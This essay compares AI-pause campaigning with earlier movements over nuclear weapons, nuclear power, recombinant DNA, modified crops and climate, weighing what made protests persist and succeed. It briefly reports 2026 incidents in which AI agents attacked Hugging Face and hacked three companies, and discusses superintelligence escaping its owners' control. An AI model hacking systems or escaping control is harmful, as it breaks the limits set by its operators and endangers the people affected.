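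In *How to Save the World*, Meyer argues that movements against nuclear weapons fade partly because of how governments respond to protest, not simply because people get tired. In his account, the movements grow when experts and politicians who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. Many different people can then unite behind a simple demand. If the government starts to look capable of managing the problem, protest seems less urgent and the coalition becomes harder to hold together. This can happen even if the government doesn't meet the demand, as when Reagan never agreed to a nuclear freeze.

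In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) connects this to the design of American politics, which gives moderate dissenters a place in ordinary institutions and leaves radicals on the margins. The Freeze's early success in Congress therefore endangered the movement, because supporters could believe that their representatives had taken over the work even though the resolution stopped nothing.

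Cortright thinks historians exaggerate the decline. Membership of SANE, an older disarmament group, kept rising after 1984, and a parallel campaign helped to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. The Freeze merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined organisation still exists. This is good evidence that committed activists carried on, but those campaigns relied on lobbying and never again drew a crowd as large as the one in Central Park.

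### Whether the Freeze changed policy

Wittner thinks the movement eventually succeeded. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated. But in April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, met Western disarmament activists and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking. In 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

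Other writers give the activists much less credit. The historian Paul Lettow traced Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons back to well before the Freeze. The political scientist John Mueller, whose 1989 book Boyer reviewed unfavourably, thought that major war was dying out anyway and that the antinuclear movement was misguided. Many conservatives believe that Reagan's military build-up led the Soviets to negotiate. Gorbachev also had urgent economic reasons to spend less on weapons.

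Politicians rarely admit that protesters changed their minds, so Meyer recommends looking for changes in policy that are hard to explain without the protests. By that test, the strongest case is that the protests influenced Reagan's language and his return to negotiations. The timing fits, and his officials were worried enough to set up an interdepartmental group to fight the Freeze. David Gergen, then Reagan's communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme.

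The case for crediting the Freeze with the treaties is weaker, since the treaties also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign them. Meyer thinks renewed arms control helped Gorbachev continue his domestic reforms. If so, the movement may have had its greatest effect after its mass protests had ended.

### Psychic numbing and the despair workshops

Caldicott wanted her "bombing run" talk to break through what the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "psychic numbing", according to Voices of Democracy's *Helen Caldicott, "Stop the Nuclear Madness"*. Lifton had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, though they could see that people were dying around them. He thought this had protected them from being overwhelmed. He later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear war similarly know about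 the danger without feeling it.

The idea is plausible but hard to test. A person who seems unmoved by nuclear war may be numb, or may just think it unlikely. Even if he is numb, it is unclear what would help. Caldicott thought a vivid description would rouse him, while the 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists claimed that "bombing run" talks had numbed many people further. Neither had compared audiences who heard such a talk with similar people who didn't. The experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected partly support Caldicott's view for newcomers, but provide little evidence about activists who had already heard her five times.

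Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, began running "despair and empowerment" workshops in the late 1970s. She assumed that the people who came were already distressed but hid it for fear of breaking down or upsetting others. In one exercise, people completed sentences about their fears for the world while a partner listened without replying. Macy then encouraged them to see their pain as a sign of how much they cared about other people, and they finished by planning what they would do next. Many left with companions and a task, and both seem to help campaigners keep going.

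The evidence that the workshops worked comes mostly from people who attended and liked them. Research on other kinds of counselling gives some reason for caution. In a 2002 review, Suzanna Rose and colleagues found that a single session of debriefing after a traumatic event did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial the people who had it did worse. The result may not apply to worried volunteers, because those patients had just been through accidents or assaults. Even so, an AI group that invites members to talk about extinction should make the discussion voluntary and check on them afterwards.

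### Activists who stayed for decades

For *The Persistent Activist* (1997), James Downton and Paul Wehr interviewed members of Colorado's peace movement, including some who had moved to other causes or given up. Those who stayed had arranged their lives to leave room for activism. They thought of themselves as peace activists, had partners or friends who supported the work, felt close to others in the movement and had ways of dealing with burnout. The sample was small and people were explaining their lives in hindsight, so a supportive partner may have been a cause of staying or a result of it.

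The most persistent activists took the greatest risks. Members of the Plowshares movement, which Catholic pacifists started in 1980, break into weapons sites, symbolically damage equipment and wait for the police. In 2002 three nuns aged between 54 and 67 entered a missile site in Colorado wearing white protective suits labelled "Citizens Weapons Inspection Team", and went to prison for it.

Times Higher Education's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* describes how the sociologist Sharon Nepstad compared Plowshares groups in six countries, using 54 surveys and 35 interviews. The American movement lasted, partly because members of its close-knit religious communities supported one another through prison sentences. The Swedish movement broke up over internal disputes. Meyer's endorsement of Nepstad in *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* said that a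 kind of faith, which even atheists could have, let activists continue when their political chances got worse. Many of the activists thought they had a duty to act whatever the consequences.

This resembles the appeal to duty that Benford heard from disarmament activists in Texas. Because such a duty holds whether or not activists succeed, it gives them little reason to drop a tactic that isn't working. AI campaigners who hope for a treaty would do better to copy the Plowshares communities' mutual support than their indifference to results.

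### How far the comparison with AI holds

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed 70,000 to 80,000 people immediately, so the scientists never had to prove that such weapons were dangerous. AI campaigners have no example of the danger that people agree on. Like them, the Freeze warned of something that had never happened, a war with thousands of warheads, but people could imagine it by multiplying the destruction of Hiroshima. It takes many more steps to get from AI agents breaking into companies' computers to human extinction.

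Experts are also more divided about AI. The atomic scientists largely agreed that other countries would get the bomb and that there was no defence against it, but some wanted control through the United Nations and others a world government. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger is real. More agreement among them would help campaigners but would not be enough, since Truman ignored scientists who were right about the Soviet bomb.

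A nuclear freeze would have required governments to restrain themselves, whereas an AI pause would require them to restrain companies. That should be easier in some ways, because governments already regulate companies, and employees like Jacob Coxon can resign and speak without revealing military secrets. But companies can move abroad and pay for election campaigns. Checking compliance may also be harder, because satellite photographs can show missile silos but not what the computers in a data centre are doing.

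Supporters of nuclear weapons said the weapons deterred attack. AI companies promise cures and wealth, and over a billion people already use their products. Under a pause, those people would give up whatever later products might do for them. The argument that America must build superintelligence before China does closely resembles the argument for deterrence, and the nuclear history is most useful here.

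Boyer's warning applies even if he exaggerates how much the scientists' campaign influenced opinion in 1950. People who learn that a technology is immensely powerful may decide that their own country needs it first. AI campaigners have a better answer to this than the atomic scientists did, because they think a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would be beyond its owner's control. A country gains nothing by winning a race to build something that kills its own people. However, campaigners who convince a politician that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that it would be uncontrollable, give him a strong reason to race and may do more harm than if they had not spoken to him.

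Forsberg's approach also suits AI campaigns. Asking both sides to stop, with inspections, made the Freeze popular even when most Americans distrusted the Soviet Union. Activists still faced accusations of disloyalty. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. AI campaigners who ask America and China to stop together can expect similar accusations, but they should find that demand easier to defend than a pause by one country.

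Campaigners may find concessions harder to handle than opposition. A government could respond to a surge of protest with safety audits, a new institute and talks with China, while companies went on building more capable systems. Many supporters would reasonably feel that somebody was dealing with the problem. Meyer advises movements to claim even modest gains like these as victories and to keep organising. PauseAI could prepare by saying in advance which measures would make people safer and what it would demand next.

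He also thinks that movements have to survive the long periods when few people care, to be ready when an opportunity comes. Forsberg could start quickly in 1979 because peace groups already had members, offices and decades of experience. The advice is harder to follow if AI develops as fast as many campaigners expect. Opponents of nuclear weapons had several waves of public concern over forty years, but people who expect superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 may get only one.

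## Comparison with the movements over nuclear power, genetic engineering and climate

Like AI campaigners, opponents of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and fossil fuels fought companies that were selling something people wanted. American utilities stopped ordering reactors for decades, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years. Protest contributed much more to the European halt than to the American one. Biologists once paused part of their own research without any street protest.

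### The Seabrook occupation

In 1976 the people of Seabrook, a small coastal town in New Hampshire, voted against a nuclear power station there, but the electricity company and the state went ahead. Opponents from across New England formed the Clamshell Alliance to block construction. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, they were worried about radiation from normal operation, a major accident and the high cost of building the plant. Of these, the construction cost did the company the most damage.

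Police arrested 18 people at the Seabrook nuclear plant construction site on 1 August 1976 and 180 three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people occupied the site with tents and signs such as "Split Wood, Not Atoms", according to HISTORY.com's *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site*. Police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Hundreds refused to pay bail, so the state had to hold them in National Guard armouries for almost two weeks. They used the time to train and get to know one another. On 13 May the state released the last 550 without bail, because keeping them was too expensive.

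According to Narco News, everyone who took part had to train in nonviolence and join an "affinity group" of six to twenty people. Each group organised itself within the Alliance's rules. Someone who wanted to drop out would have had to tell a dozen people they knew, which fits what McAdam found about friendship and Freedom Summer. Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024) says that members were committed "to each other" as well as to the cause, and that they gave their plans to the police and the company in advance. This is the Alliance's own flattering account. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, a newspaper report from the time, describes an unusually broad group, with farmers, doctors, housewives and blue-collar workers among its supporters.

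The Alliance made decisions by consensus, which helped people trust one another but worked badly once they disagreed about strategy. In 1978 the state offered to allow a legal rally instead of another occupation, and some leaders accepted before every local group had agreed. The rally was the biggest yet, with perhaps 20,000 people, but many members felt betrayed. The Alliance then split over whether cutting fences counted as violence. In *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991), the historian Barbara Epstein traces much of the Alliance's collapse to its use of consensus. PauseAI's central control has its own drawbacks, but it should make such deadlock less likely.

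### Three Mile Island and the end of new orders

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Well over 100,000 people fled the area, although later studies found no clear evidence that the radiation killed anyone. Less than six weeks after the accident, at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington, and in September nearly 200,000 attended a rally in New York.

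The movement could respond so quickly because it already existed. Activists around the country had copied the Clamshell Alliance, a model for many other campaigns according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI to be equally ready, but it was still small when the AI accidents of 2026 happened. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and Google's announcement that its models had hacked three companies.

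American reactor orders fell sharply before the Seabrook occupation. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, when the Clamshell Alliance did not yet exist. Electricity use was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made it very expensive to spend ten years building a power station. Activists have still credited the occupation with a great deal. Common Dreams (2007) called it a "definitive victory over corporate power" and pointed out that no American reactor ordered since the protesters' release had been completed. This was true at the time, but it was also true of reactors ordered in the three years before the occupation.

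Protest could still make this worse for the companies. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 12% interest for an unfinished reactor, every year of delay adds at least $240 million to its debt before the reactor has sold any electricity. Opponents caused some of the delays through lawsuits and licensing hearings, and after Three Mile Island regulators demanded costly changes. Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation for the Seabrook plant, and this held up the finished reactor for years. The company building the plant went bankrupt in 1988. In 1977 it had expected two reactors to cost about $2 billion, but the owners spent more than $6 billion on one, which opened in 1990, and abandoned the other.

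France also had large and sometimes violent protests against nuclear power, but it built dozens of reactors. In a 1986 comparison of four countries, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that France's centralised state gave opponents few ways to interfere, while American opponents could use courts, state regulators and public hearings. Protest seems to have helped stop American reactors mainly by adding delay and expense to projects already in financial trouble. The leading AI companies can raise enormous sums, so delay alone would probably hurt them less.

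### The scientists' pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a relative of a human gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment, including some that would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

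As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere respected the pause. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them. In 1976 the American government turned these precautions into rules for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

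Several things made the pause easy. It lasted only about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants that officials could withdraw. There was hardly any biotechnology industry to lose money. The scientists also had a selfish reason to be careful, since they expected that if they did nothing, politicians would write stricter rules.

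The public had almost no say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months while a panel of ordinary residents studied them. After listening to the evidence, the panel reached much the same conclusion as the experts and let the work continue with a few extra precautions.

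The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar in 2017 to agree on principles for their field, and its 2023 letter asked for a pause of about the same length as Berg's. By then, however, the laboratories had investors, rivals and a product with over 100 million users. No public agency can stop them by withdrawing a grant, though some of their leaders have since moved closer to Berg's position. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, and Millar reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

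### How shoppers stopped modified crops

Soya that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive weedkiller first reached Europe in 1996. In the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after officials had spent years saying beef was safe. Many Europeans therefore distrusted assurances about new food. Greenpeace blocked ships carrying the soya, and activists pulled up test crops. Campaigners warned that modified food might harm people's health, that modified genes might spread to wild plants, and that a few companies would control the world's seeds.

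Iceland, a British frozen food chain, promised in 1998 to remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products, and the big supermarkets followed within about a year. In June 1999 ministers from five European countries said they would block new approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The EU approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until May 2004.

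Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops ended in 2004, and the EU has since approved dozens of them for import, mostly to feed animals. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, rightly doubted that Europe still has a moratorium, citing its many imports and the one kind of modified maize it grows. But European farmers still grow very little modified food, and supermarkets rarely sell it.

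The sociologist Rachel Schurman attributed the activists' success to features of the industry. A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's food and competed for customers' trust. Ordinary soya was easy to buy, and the modified kind was designed to help farmers, so shoppers gave up nothing by refusing it. Once one chain had dropped modified ingredients, its rivals looked careless if they kept them. Activists therefore had to frighten only a few companies. They also got results within months, which must have helped to keep them going. The larger groups had paid staff and decades of experience.

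The two cases suggest that experts and consumers restrain a technology differently. Berg's colleagues acted quickly, restricted only particular experiments and stopped worrying when the evidence reassured them. Consumers kept modified food off the shelves for far longer, but many went on refusing it after large reviews had found the approved crops no riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Governments could not easily overrule them. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that Europe's delays had broken trade rules, but consumers could still refuse to buy the food.

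AI campaigners would find a boycott much harder. People like their chatbots, and a person who gives one up is no safer from superintelligence. Companies could also use their most capable systems for their own research without selling them, so there would be nothing to boycott.

### Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion

In August 2018, 15-year-old Greta Thunberg began sitting outside the Swedish parliament with a placard instead of going to school. Just over a year later, organisers counted about four million people at school strikes on a single day. She warned that "our house is on fire" and told business leaders "I want you to panic". She had no expertise or office, and told politicians to listen to scientists instead of her. Like Jacob Coxon, she had given something up, in her case her education. Children could copy her by missing school on a Friday.

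A movement that forms around one person can suffer when that person's interests change. Thunberg later also campaigned for the Palestinians, and in 2023 the German branch of the school strikes publicly distanced itself from what she and the movement's international account had posted about Gaza.

Extinction Rebellion, which British activists launched in October 2018, warned that climate change could destroy civilisation. It demanded that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025 and let an assembly of ordinary citizens decide how. In April 2019 its members blocked parts of central London for eleven days, and police arrested more than 1,000 of them. To prevent burnout, it encouraged what it called a regenerative culture, in which local groups shared meals, rested and looked after people who had been arrested.

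Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits Extinction Rebellion with getting politicians to use that language, which seems fair. In June Britain became the first large economy to set a legal target of net zero by 2050. The government had asked its official advisers about a new target two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched, so the protests didn't start the process, but they probably made the law easier to pass and may have sped it up. The government never accepted the 2025 date.

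Disruption also angered some of the public. In October 2019 two activists climbed onto a London Underground train during the morning rush hour, and commuters dragged them down. The pandemic then kept people at home, and new laws gave the police more power over protests. On 1 January 2023, under the headline "We Quit", Extinction Rebellion announced a temporary move away from public disruption, saying it would "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". That April it held a lawful four-day protest with about 200 other organisations. It claimed 60,000 people came, but the government ignored its demands.

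Too much else changed between 2019 and 2023 to conclude that protests work only when they are disruptive. In 2019 climate change was a fresh subject for most of the press, and Theresa May wanted an achievement to leave behind as prime minister. By 2023 the government had already passed its main climate law, and the press was busy with the cost of living.

American activists had more success with narrower targets. Cheon (2026), in *Anti-fossil Fuel Activism and Climate Change*, describes how campaigners delayed and then stopped Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried Canadian oil to the United States. President Obama refused the pipeline a permit, President Trump granted one, and President Biden cancelled it in 2021. A single pipeline gave people a clear decision to fight over, but stopping it did little to reduce the world's demand for oil.

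AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that American climate activists' biggest mistake was allying with the Democrats, which made it harder for Republicans to agree with them and made the movement less effective at passing laws. Its main advice is therefore to find allies in both parties, though it notes that one movement's history is limited evidence. PauseAI US is trying to do this. Its organising director, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners should avoid polarisation "at all costs".

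### Apocalyptic optimism and losses already suffered

Dana Fisher, a sociologist who has surveyed American protesters for many years, calls herself an "apocalyptic optimist". In *Saving Ourselves* (2024), she argues that people can still deal with climate change, but governments and companies will not act on the scale needed until disasters have hurt enough people to cause a mass uprising. She wants activists to prepare by strengthening their communities, so that people can survive the disasters and turn their anger into political pressure.

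This helps activists keep going because a year without progress doesn't prove them wrong. It also gives them something useful to do in the meantime, since a neighbourhood that is ready for floods is better off whether or not an uprising follows. But people may instead respond to a disaster by rebuilding their homes, blaming migrants or moving away. Floods and fires have already killed many people without producing an uprising on the scale Fisher expects.

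PauseAI's plan also depends on a shock, but AI may not cause a suitable one. Climate change is likely to unfold through many local disasters, leaving survivors who can organise. If a superintelligence killed everyone without causing a smaller catastrophe first, nobody would be left to protest. AI campaigners can use Fisher's approach only if a serious but limited accident happens early enough. Even then, they need to give people something better to do than prepare a flood plan while they wait.

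In a 2018 paper, the Swedish sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn studied environmentalists who think catastrophe has already happened, is happening now or can no longer be prevented, an outlook they called "postapocalyptic". They found that loss need not make people passive. Islanders losing their land to the sea, for example, can demand compensation and help to move. Grief can also bring people together, and someone who has already lost a home doesn't need persuading that the danger is real.

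Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's suicide, and illustrators who have lost work, could organise in the same way. They would have good reasons to keep going even if superintelligence were decades away. But they might reasonably settle for compensation or age limits, since they would be campaigning over losses they have already suffered rather than the risk of extinction.

### Social Change Lab's research

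Social Change Lab, the British research group behind the study of Just Stop Oil, has tried hardest to draw lessons from other movements for AI campaigners. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) described a small movement, mostly in rich countries, divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. It called for more coordination and more money for local organising. Rogers told Transformer that climate groups hold together because they all want to limit warming, and wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on a similar goal.

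In its June 2025 Waging Nonviolence article, Social Change Lab listed five things that movements need: a shared grievance, a trigger event (such as the Chernobyl disaster for opponents of nuclear power), leaders with a good story, resources, and a political system open to change. It argued that AI had not yet had its trigger event or found its Greta Thunberg. Both had arguably arrived by the end of September 2026, with the hacking by AI agents and with Coxon, but no mass movement appeared in the following two months.

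This doesn't refute the list, because AI campaigners still had little money and most of the public still had no strong grievance. But the list is hard to test. Anyone can look back at a successful movement and find a leader and a trigger, and many failed movements probably had them too. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a $52,750 funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab proposed to study this more carefully by interviewing 20 to 30 people and applying qualitative comparative analysis to earlier campaigns over nuclear technology, modified crops and biotechnology. Researchers using this method record which conditions were present in each case, then look for combinations associated with success. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so even a dozen movements would leave most combinations unobserved.

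*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, describes a trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how willing people were to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so they don't mean that only 14% of people would act to prevent extinction. More than a quarter of all participants went on to sign a real petition for regulation. Extinction also came last in the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not include environmental harms.

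The issues that make people fear AI may also differ from those that lead them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that in another Social Change Lab study, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

In a third trial, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of defending protest on 3,493 British adults (*Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*). Only one, giving examples of protests that had worked, made people more likely to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was just two percentage points. People who read those examples also became more confident that protest makes a difference. AI campaigners could try the same approach, though a click is a very small commitment and none of the messages was about AI. They would also have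 to choose their examples honestly. Seabrook is a weaker example than the supermarkets, because rising costs contributed so much to the outcome.

Social Change Lab's sympathies may have influenced its findings. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and some of its money comes from groups that support climate activism. But it did publish results that campaigners may not like, including the poor showing for extinction.

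### How closely AI resembles these cases

People who lived near Seabrook could see the nuclear plant being built, and anyone could imagine eating genetically modified soya. Data centres now give opponents of AI something equally visible. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose data centres, and that these groups stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. It compares the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than marching, but the petition did stop the project.

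*The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) presents local campaigns against data centres as a powerful new direction for climate action. They may be less useful to people worried about extinction. Most of the protesters object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and a company can meet those complaints, or build somewhere else, and carry on training more powerful models. Campaigners who want data centre protests to reduce the risk of extinction will have to connect them to a demand about what the computers are used for.

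Europeans could replace genetically modified soya with ordinary soya, and Americans could replace nuclear power with coal and gas. Climate activists had a harder task until solar power became a cheap substitute for fossil fuels. A pause in AI development would leave people with existing AI, which is good enough for someone who wants help with an email, but not for a patient hoping that better AI will find a cure or a government that thinks its rival will have better AI.

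AI campaigners have an advantage over climate activists because only a few companies build the most capable systems. Millions of businesses burn fossil fuels, which is one reason climate activists concentrated on pipelines. Staff at the leading AI companies could also put pressure on their employers. Jacobs (2026), in *What the climate movement can learn from organized labor*, argues that climate activists need workers who can strike and shut down the economy. A strike by a few hundred researchers might shut down an AI company. Waging Nonviolence points out that Google gave up a military AI project after its workers protested.

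A small number of opponents can still be powerful. The commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* also argued that no earlier movement had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The post's author replied that nuclear, biotechnology and fossil fuel companies had lobbied hard too, and that an industry doesn't necessarily spend as much as it could. The reply is fair about the past, but AI companies have more reason than most to spend what they can.

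The greatest difference may be how much time campaigners have. European ministers blocked new approvals three years after modified soya arrived, which was unusually fast. Climate activists have campaigned for decades. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, warns that people working on AI may have less time to learn the same lessons.

Rapid change also makes it hard to choose a demand. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* points out that a movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Experts can update a technical limit every few months, but a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same. This is a good reason not to campaign for a particular technical limit, but a weaker objection to "don't build superintelligence", which made as much sense in 2026 as in 2023.

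### Whether these movements blocked useful technology

Some people think opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops did more harm than good, and that AI campaigners should not want to resemble them. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* recommended studying the treaties that protected the ozone layer, but wanted AI safety to be "clearly different from people who had protested railroads".

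Deaths from coal pollution are the main evidence against the nuclear protesters. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mostly by replacing fuels that pollute the air. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and in 2019 three economists estimated that burning more coal in their place was killing about 1,100 people a year. Critics of the campaign against genetically modified crops often mention Golden Rice, which scientists designed to prevent blindness and death among children who lack vitamin A. More than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter in 2016 asking Greenpeace to stop opposing it.

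Activists can reply that they were only partly responsible. High costs would have stopped many American reactors anyway. Golden Rice had technical problems as well as opponents. Early versions contained too little of the nutrient, and some later ones produced poor harvests. But activists who make this argument also have to claim less credit for the halt. If they defeated the nuclear industry, they are partly responsible for the coal that replaced it.

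AI campaigners can also reply that a pause is reversible. American companies eventually started building reactors again, and two new ones opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart its undamaged reactor to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. Extinction would be permanent, but so would the deaths of people waiting for a cure. Campaigners therefore have to show that the danger is large enough to justify the delay.

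Suppose that more advanced AI would save ten million lives a year, and a pause would delay it by five years. The pause would then lead to 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could easily think a pause would do this, but if the chance is 0.1%, even removing the danger completely would save only eight million people on average.
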